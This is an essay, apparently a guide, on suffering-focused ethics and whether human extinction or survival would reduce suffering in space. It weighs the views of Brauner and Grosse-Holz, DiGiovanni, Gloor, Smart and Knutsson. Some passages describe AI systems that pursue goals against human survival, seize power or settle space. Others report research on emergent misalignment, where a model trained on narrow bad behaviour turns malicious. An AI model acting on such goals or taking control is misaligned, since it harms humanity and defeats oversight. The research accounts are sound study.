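Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people who expect human settlement of space to be worse than an empty universe should be less inclined to favour human extinction, because space might not stay empty without us. Other animals would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve a technological civilisation, and aliens might reach this part of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that such settlers would probably share fewer of our considered values than our own descendants would, so people who expect human settlement to be bad should expect theirs to be even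 worse.

The argument gives her a reason to change her estimate, but it may not reverse her conclusion. Let p be the chance that somebody else settles space if humans die out, a the share of the human region that they would reach, and x the amount of suffering they would cause in each part of it, compared with humans. Leaving aside what happens on Earth, human extinction increases suffering only if

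p × a × x > 1.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate p at 30%. With that value, if the other settlers reached the whole region, they would have to cause more than 3.3 times as much suffering as humans in each part of it. DiGiovanni points out that they would probably reach less, since a new species on Earth would need millions of years to develop and aliens might need billions. If they reached only half the region, they would have to cause more than 6.7 times as much suffering in each part they reached.

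There is hardly any evidence about x, because humans are the only technological species anyone has observed. DiGiovanni mentions that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and, to some extent, to animals, but he also mentions factory farming, genocide and a capacity for planned aggression that is unusual among primates. None of this shows how aliens would behave. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves note that intelligent ants might cooperate better than humans and so be less likely to lose control of artificial intelligence. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* leans only tentatively towards the view that survival is good, because if humans are more likely than the average species to build a dangerous machine, it might be better for another species to take their place.

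One reader of DiGiovanni's reply suggested that the aliens most likely to arrive may be those who care least about suffering. A civilisation that values spreading life whatever its quality would, other things being equal, settle more space than one that first considers whether the new inhabitants will suffer. DiGiovanni found this reasonable, but answered that evolution might not produce beings so devoted to spreading life. He also accepted that humans who met such aliens might end up fighting them, which could cause more suffering than leaving the region to them. Even if x is large, human survival reduces suffering only if humans can keep the other settlers out without a terrible conflict.

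### Why the cause of extinction matters

An AI system that killed everyone could still settle space, unlike a virus. Advanced AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials. Gloor therefore expects such a system to settle space. He contrasts this with a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would set technology back.

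| Cause of human extinction | What might remain on Earth | Who might settle space |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, nuclear winter or extreme climate change | Many animals, including fish, birds and crustaceans | A species that evolves later, or aliens |
| The worst asteroid impacts or nanotechnology | Perhaps nothing that can feel | Aliens |
| AI with goals of its own | Perhaps only machines, if they block the Sun to collect its energy | The AI, probably soon |

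Suppose that other settlers would cause as much suffering as humans and reach the same region. With Brauner and Grosse-Holz's 30% chance that others would settle it, extinction by pandemic would remove 70% of the expected suffering in space. If an AI killed humanity and was certain to settle the region, extinction would remove none of it. Without the assumption of equal suffering, the result in the AI case would depend on whether the AI caused more or less suffering than humans would have.

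Gloor expects a compassionate AI to accept some loss of efficiency to avoid creating suffering minds, and an indifferent one not to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise think that nearly all moral views favour space settlement inspired by human values. DiGiovanni disagrees very tentatively, and finds it plausible that an AI with alien goals would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Extinction by AI would reduce suffering in space only if the AI caused less of it than humans would have. Some such AIs might feel nothing and have no need to create minds that do. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* suggests that, on some suffering-focused views, an AI like this could be better than humans who spread suffering across the galaxy.

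An AI with almost the right values (a "near miss") could cause more suffering than one with goals unrelated to human values. Gloor therefore thinks research on aligning AI with human values is about neutral or slightly good for reducing suffering if researchers pay little attention to the worst errors, and very good if they work hard to avoid them.

The danger from AI also affects the value of preventing other causes of extinction. People saved from a pandemic may later build an AI they cannot control, so any comparison of extinction by pandemic with survival must count the suffering that AI might cause as a possible result of survival.

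### What descendants would want, and what they could repair

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider who might replace humans, but they begin by asking what would happen if humanity took life as it is now into space, and they build a rough mathematical model to answer this. Total welfare in the model is positive if they weight each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root of that number. With the square root, an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth as much as a human, rather than a millionth. Nobody knows which method is right, so today's animals and people provide little guidance, even for someone who counts happiness as well as suffering.

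Brauner and Grosse-Holz then compare our descendants' preferences with those we would have after long and careful reflection. They argue that descendants might want the same things, or things to which we would be indifferent, but would hardly ever want exactly the opposite. Of the countless aims they might have, very few would consist of promoting what we consider bad. Powerful descendants would therefore put far more effort into creating happy minds than tortured ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these deliberate efforts to outweigh harmful side effects, and conclude that space settlement would be good on most views that value welfare, but not on those that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

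DiGiovanni objects that long reflection may not correct a bias that every surviving species shares. Evolution favours beings who think life is worth its pains, and cultures that discourage having children tend to disappear. Our descendants might therefore be wiser than we are and still spread life despite the suffering it involves. Like David Althaus, he thinks a very good future is harder to bring about than a very bad one, because more things have to go right.

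Survival could still be valuable if it allowed wiser people to decide later whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that this helps only a little, and illustrate why with invented figures. Suppose there is an even chance that a suffering-focused view is the one we would accept after reflection, and an independent even chance that the people in charge will be good rather than indifferent. If the view is correct, settlement is worth −10 under good people and −100 under indifferent ones. Good people would recognise this and stay at home, which removes the −10. The expected gain is

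0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5,

while the indifferent people still contribute an expected loss of 25. The freedom to choose later is least useful in the futures that contain the most suffering. Both DiGiovanni and Gloor agree with this.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's most direct appeal to suffering-focused readers is that descendants might relieve suffering that already exists in the universe. They give a 20% chance that, with more knowledge, we would discover beings or things out there whose condition matters morally. One speculative possibility is that basic physical matter has feelings. They assume that in this case descendants would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad, and that altruists would control 40 times as many resources as people with the opposite aims. If it takes as much effort to relieve a unit of suffering as to create one, the ratio of suffering relieved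 to suffering created is

0.20 × 0.25 × 40 = 2.

Survival would then relieve twice as much suffering as it created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the inputs "wild guesses". They describe the result as an upper bound because descendants might run out of suffering to relieve.

DiGiovanni accepts the other figures but thinks no one should assume a ratio of resources above 10 to 1, since many people who mean to help would do so by creating more life, and more suffering with it. This lowers the ratio of the two effects from 2 to 0.5, which reverses the conclusion. The two effects are equal at 20 to 1, or at 40 to 1 if the chance of finding existing suffering is 10% instead of 20%, which is easy to believe given Gloor's point about an apparently empty universe. No observation supports 40 to 1 over 10 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz can point out that most people today would rather others were happy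 than miserable, but the calculation requires a prediction about the aims of beings who may live millions of years from now.

### Catastrophes that humanity survives

Most disasters that could kill everyone are much more likely to kill only some people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see this as a reason to prevent them, because a collapse could leave the survivors with worse values or start an arms race in dangerous technology. They roughly estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. Efforts to reduce the risk of extinction may also promote peace and cooperation between countries.

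Gloor estimates a probability of about 80 to 93% that a large catastrophe from biological or nuclear weapons would only delay space settlement. Survivors would still have domesticated crops and animals and already mined metals, and slow growth over a very long time could make up for the loss of easily accessible fossil fuels. But he has said he knows less about this subject than about others he has written on, and mostly relies on people who have studied it more. Regions have recovered from wars and plagues, but a worldwide industrial civilisation has never collapsed, so there is no example of one recovering.

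A delay of a few thousand years would hardly change the amount of space that a civilisation could settle, but a collapse could change what kind of civilisation settled it. Suppose that the present civilisation, if it continues, can be expected to produce 100 units of suffering in space. A catastrophe has a 90% chance of only delaying settlement and a 10% chance of preventing it for good. If the rebuilt civilisation would produce 130 units, the expected suffering after the catastrophe is

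0.90 × 130 + 0.10 × 0 = 117.

The catastrophe has increased expected suffering by 17 units, in addition to the suffering of its immediate victims. If the rebuilt civilisation were no worse than the present one, expected suffering in space would fall to 90. It would be unchanged if the rebuilt civilisation produced about 11% more suffering than the present one would have. With Gloor's range, this break-even increase is 25% if the chance of mere delay is 80%, and about 7.5% if it is 93%. These figures assume that nobody else settles space if humans do not. If somebody else might, the break-even increase would be smaller.

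The calculation depends on whether a rebuilt civilisation would be worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw on the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that the present period of social progress is unusually promising and might not resume after an interruption. Paul Christiano thought that a civilisation that recovered would regain most of Earth's potential for doing good. Gloor thinks things would more likely than not go worse the second time, but he isn't confident. Without cheap fossil fuels, people would probably be poorer at each level of technology. They might also have been civilised for longer by the time they reached our level, which could make them wiser or merely more conformist.

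DiGiovanni agrees that a collapse could leave people less humane and less able to cooperate, but adds that it would make advanced space technology slightly less likely. On balance, he thinks preventing the catastrophes that would most damage cooperation is potentially worthwhile. He doubts that this supports efforts aimed mainly at preventing extinction, since anyone who wants more cooperation could promote it directly.

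Gloor thinks measures that help survivors rebuild would probably increase suffering if they only made recovery more likely, because they would make space settlement more likely in a world that might be more dangerous than ours. But stockpiles or new sources of food could also prevent the worst hardship and let people rebuild from a stronger position, with less damage to their values and institutions. He does not know which effect would be larger.

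Brauner and Grosse-Holz find targeted work to prevent extinction roughly neutral, with high uncertainty, for someone whose values are strongly suffering-focused, held with great confidence, and very different from most people's. The exception is extinction caused by AI, which they think such a person should probably want to prevent. Gloor considers work to prevent extinction from other causes unpromising and possibly harmful from a suffering-focused point of view.

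Brian Tomasik once hoped that preventing catastrophes would be good even for a pure negative utilitarian. He became less hopeful when he considered that some catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered disease, might be fairly likely to kill everyone instead of just causing chaos. By the calculation above, if only half of such attacks left survivors who later settled space, the rebuilt civilisation would have to produce more than twice as much suffering as ours would before the attacks increased the expected suffering in space.

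## Forced extinction, cooperation and action under disagreement

Concluding that human extinction would reduce suffering does not settle whether anyone may cause it. The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to permit causing extinction for that reason.

### The benevolent world-exploder

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If the only duty is to minimise suffering, the ruler must use it. Smart thought that we would "assuredly regard such an action as wicked", and that a utilitarian who also counts happiness can say it is wrong because it would destroy enjoyment.

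He applied the same reasoning to ordinary murder. On this view, the toothache and illness a man has yet to suffer usually outweigh the brief pain of a stabbing, so killing him would usually benefit him. His family's grief and the fear of disorder count against it, but a state could deal with the disorder by licensing murders.

Karl Popper's other two principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, might seem to rule out the weapon, since a ruler who destroys the world is presumably a tyrant. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run after the explosion. His answer works against someone who opposes tyranny only for its effects, but not against someone who thinks killing people who want to live is wrong in itself.

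### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Knutsson replied in *The World Destruction Argument* that total utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable. Suppose someone could kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with new ones, perhaps sentient machines, whose future would contain slightly more happiness minus suffering. Total utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the beings killed were living in a paradise without any suffering. Dale Jamieson discussed a version of this argument in 1984, but Knutsson notes that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they have continued to cite Smart's.

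The replacement can even increase suffering. In an invented example, the present population's future contains 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while the replacements' future contains 1,000 and 800. Happiness minus suffering rises from 100 to 200, so a total utilitarian must approve of the killing, while a negative utilitarian must oppose it because suffering increases eightyfold. Knutsson finds the total utilitarian's position more objectionable, because people already accept some killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but hardly anyone accepts killing to create extra happiness.

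If the ruler can destroy people but not replace them, a negative utilitarian should use the weapon even if the future contains only one headache, whereas a total utilitarian should use it only if the future contains more suffering than happiness. Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count the situations in which each theory implies that killing everyone is right. He thinks such situations are about equally likely to arise in reality for both theories, partly because advanced AI might both kill humanity and create vast numbers of sentient successors. He does not claim to have settled this.

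They also differ in what remains afterwards. Many people who condemn Smart's ruler object both to the killing and to the empty world that follows, but replacement leaves a world full of happy beings. The parallel therefore applies to the charge that negative utilitarians would approve of mass killing, but not to the separate charge that they see no loss when happiness disappears. Toby Ord's example of a utopia reduced to muzak and potatoes illustrates that second charge without any killing.

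Some utilitarians welcome peaceful replacement. Torbjörn Tännsjö has written of stepping aside for wiser and happier successors, and imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot", but Knutsson knows of no passage in which he defends killing anyone. A participant in the online discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (2019) argued that the utilitarian case for replacement is far outweighed by the objection from contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that people could agree to. The participant added that, with billions of galaxies available, it would be ludicrous not to leave one to the beings who already exist. This is sensible advice for someone who gives weight to several moral theories, but it does not defend total utilitarianism itself, which would still favour taking the last galaxy if that raised total wellbeing. A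 negative utilitarian could also appeal to the contractarian objection.

Knutsson's argument therefore removes a reason for preferring total utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. It does not make what either theory implies acceptable, and someone who finds both implications monstrous can reject both theories.

### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence

Smart's objection is to the view that minimising suffering is our only duty. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, point out that it does not apply to the many suffering-focused views that forbid killing, count death as a harm to the victim or treat the act of destroying as bad in itself. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead changes the theory of value, basing negative utilitarianism on needs, including the need not to suffer, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

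Other reasons concern the likely results. An attempt to kill everyone would probably leave survivors, whose rebuilt civilisation might cause more suffering than ours. Vinding also thinks that people who want to reduce suffering have much more to lose than to gain from drastic methods. Most people already agree that suffering is bad, so he describes humanity's values as perhaps 30 degrees away from his own, not 180. Suppose that a shocking campaign has a 90% chance of bringing public values a little closer, worth +1, and a 10% chance of discrediting concern for suffering, worth −20. (The figures are invented.) Its expected value is

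0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

If a shocking campaign can do this, violence would do far more damage. Vinding cites psychological studies in which people judged those who keep to firm moral rules to be more trustworthy and better partners than those who decide each case by its consequences, so someone willing to kill for the greater good will find few allies.

Vinding takes another reason from Jamie Mayerfeld, who argues that people who treat moral rules as rough guides will break them whenever they calculate that they should, and that self-interest or group loyalty can distort even sincere people's calculations. Suppose that breaking a rule against violence would reduce suffering in one case out of 1,000, and that a person recognises that case but misjudges 5% of the others. About 51 cases will look justified, but only one of them (2%) will be. Someone who errs this often should keep the rule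 even when breaking it seems right.

The table sorts these reasons by whether they would survive in Smart's example.

| Reason not to kill | Would it apply to a ruler whose weapon cannot fail? |
|---|---|
| The attempt would probably fail and leave a worse world | No |
| It would destroy trust in people who want to reduce suffering | No, because nobody would be left to lose trust |
| The killer's calculation may be biased | No, because the example stipulates that suffering will fall |
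| Death harms those who want to live | Yes, but someone could weigh this harm against the suffering prevented |
| Killing violates a duty or a right | Yes, unless the duty has an exception for such cases |

A strict negative utilitarian can use only the first three reasons. Some utilitarians reply that a good person would develop a character incapable of mass killing, because such a character usually leads to the best results. Knutsson does not think this answers Smart, since the theory still implies that the killing would be right if it did minimise suffering. It might even imply that a few powerful people should be prepared to do it. The first three reasons are still very strong in practice, because no real person has the certainty that Smart gives his ruler. But anyone who thinks the ruler would act wrongly even with that certainty must appeal to a duty not to kill, or to an interest in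 living that suffering cannot easily outweigh.

### A deal between opponents

People who reject violence can still have opposed aims. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide gives the example of one group lobbying governments for space exploration while another lobbies against it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money.

Suppose total utilitarians want to settle space and strict negative utilitarians want to prevent it. In this invented example, settlement would produce 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and staying at home counts as zero. The chance of settlement is 50% if both groups lobby or neither does, 70% if only the supporters lobby, and 30% if only the opponents do. Either group can instead spend its money making settlement safer, which removes 2 units of suffering. If both lobby, the expected value is 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 45 for the supporters and 0.5 × −10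 = −5 for the opponents. Each cell of the table gives the supporters' value first.

| | Opponents lobby against settlement | Opponents pay for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters lobby for settlement | 45, −5 | 64.4, −5.6 |
| Supporters pay for safety | 27.6, −2.4 | 47, −3 |

The two groups do better if both pay for safety than if both lobby. But each group does better by lobbying, whatever the other does, so each has a motive to break the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

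Repeated dealings can help sustain the agreement. Supporters who cheat once gain 17.4 but lose 2 in every later round if the agreement collapses, so they have reason not to cheat only if they expect at least nine more rounds. Opponents gain 0.6 by cheating, so one more round is enough to deter them. A law that allowed settlement only with the safety measures in place would be more reliable than goodwill. The deal also depends on the opponents being unable to prevent settlement altogether, because otherwise they would have no reason to accept −3.

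Some researchers think cooperation could be rational even without enforcement. If two groups reason so similarly that they usually make the same choice, each can treat its own decision as evidence about the other's. In this example, the supporters should pay for safety if the chance that both groups choose the same way is above about 95%, and the opponents should if it is above about 62%. The guide describes a more ambitious version, evidential cooperation in large worlds, which applies the idea to distant agents who never meet. Someone who counts only the effects their own choice causes will reject this reasoning and lobby instead.

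### Acting when unsure which view is right

One person can also be divided between these views. In the earlier gamble with a 1% chance of a hell-like future, a total utilitarian values preventing extinction at 6.9 and preventing hell at 1.8. With an exchange rate of 30, the values are −5.2 and 52.7. Someone who is 90% confident in the first view and 10% confident in the second might average them:

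preventing extinction: 0.9 × 6.9 − 0.1 × 5.2 = 5.7
preventing hell: 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 52.7 = 6.9.

A 10% doubt is enough to change the priority if a unit of happiness has the same moral importance on both views. If a unit of suffering has the same importance instead, the second view's figures must be divided by 30. The averages are then 6.2 for preventing extinction and 1.8 for preventing hell, so preventing extinction is the priority again. Neither theory shows which comparison is correct. Lexical views make the problem worse, because even a tiny degree of confidence in one of them could determine the result.

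One can avoid comparing units by choosing actions that many plausible views support. The guide argues that this favours reducing s-risks, since most views hold that severe suffering is bad but differ on what is good. In the gamble, preventing hell is good on both views, but preventing extinction is good on one and bad on the other. However, a strict version of the rule gives a veto to views one thinks almost certainly false. A person could instead divide their effort in proportion to their confidence in each view, and let the views trade as the two groups of lobbyists do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* recommends both moral uncertainty and cooperation.

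### Does survival keep the choice open?

The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that people who are unsure about morality should prioritise preventing extinction, because extinction is irreversible, while survivors could reflect for a long time and might discover moral priorities that nobody recognises today.

The guide's reply is that survival preserves this choice only if people with roughly human values remain in control and can still act together. AI systems might take power from humans without killing them all. If people settled distant stars before they had finished reflecting, the distances would make it very hard to coordinate on any later decision.

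The disagreement is partly about timing. Surviving another century on Earth keeps most options open, but hasty space settlement afterward may close them as firmly as extinction would. Keeping the choice open therefore requires both preventing extinction and delaying irreversible steps, such as giving an AI system permanent control. People on either side can support the delay, but they will still disagree about preventing extinction when they have little confidence that responsible people will keep control of the choice.

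### What the views can support together

To find actions today that will reduce suffering in a million years, the guide suggests looking for lasting conditions, such as a stable tyranny, that people could enter fairly soon and would find hard to leave. Making such a condition less likely requires predicting only the next few decades, though it is still hard to tell which conditions would lead to the most suffering.

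Preventing conflict is one candidate. Wars between powerful states or AI systems could cause vast suffering and also destroy much that total utilitarians value. Agreements between AI companies could reduce the pressure to neglect safety in a race, and less polarised politics could make compromise easier. Keeping cruel people from power also has broad support. Stable democracies, checks on the leaders of AI companies and better security against theft of AI systems would all help. The research organisation Forethought has a more hopeful aim than the s-risk researchers, since it asks how people could reach a "near-best future", but some of its projects are the same. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes plans for work on safeguards against power grabs and on space governance.

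Concern for all sentient beings could lead people to protect farmed animals and digital minds, but it could also lead them to create many more such beings, some with miserable lives. The guide mentions a similar problem with aligning AI with human values, since alignment could give a cruel ruler a more obedient tool and increase the danger of a near miss. These risks are reasons to combine both kinds of work with rules against mistreating minds, not to prefer indifference. Antinatalists and total utilitarians can both support care in building minds that might suffer, as in Metzinger's proposed moratorium.

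Priorities differ beyond this common ground. Total utilitarians have a strong reason to prevent pandemics that could end humanity, and eventually to create happy populations. Suffering-focused people may leave both tasks to others. Antinatalists will keep arguing against births, and efilists will object that no safeguard can eliminate the risk of suffering.

People also disagree about how much to prioritize reducing present suffering. Vinding notes that if the annual extinction risk were only 0.1%, virtually all the suffering people can influence would occur within the next 1,000 to 10,000 years. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. A constant risk of this size would strengthen the case for helping animals and people who are suffering now, unless future suffering grows very fast.

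### What two s-risk organisations work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity in London, concentrates on advanced AI. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes experiments on the "personas" that language models adopt. Staff contributed to research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving maliciously in other situations. They also worked on "inoculation prompting", in which researchers explicitly request the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Unpublished experiments examine whether training models on games where one player's gain is another's loss makes them spiteful.

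Their other main subject is bargaining between AI systems. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change in how representatives negotiate that leaves every party at least as well off as before. One proposed example is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, an additional and harmless one, so that anyone who wants to threaten the system will target that goal instead of threatening to cause suffering. The staff are drafting proposals for AI companies and studying when promoting such methods could backfire. For 2026 they planned to hire up to three more experimental researchers and sought $400,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, lists grantmaking and education about emerging technologies, such as AI, as charitable purposes.

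The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic Plan* sets out three areas of research: suffering-focused ethics, s-risks, and the choice of practical priorities. The Center's staff commit to cooperating with people who have other aims. They remain agnostic about how best to influence advanced AI, because they are unsure whether, when and in what form it will arrive. *Why Donate to the Center for Reducing Suffering?* lists recent essays, including one by Teo Ajantaival on aims that people with different values could share, and two by Vinding on acting when long-term effects are unknown.

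The Center for Reducing Suffering announced a second introductory fellowship on s-risks in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) and planned to publish Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose* early in 2026. It hoped to raise $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time employees. Both organisations' accounts describe research, training and outreach, but neither gives a measure of how much this work has reduced the probability of an s-risk.
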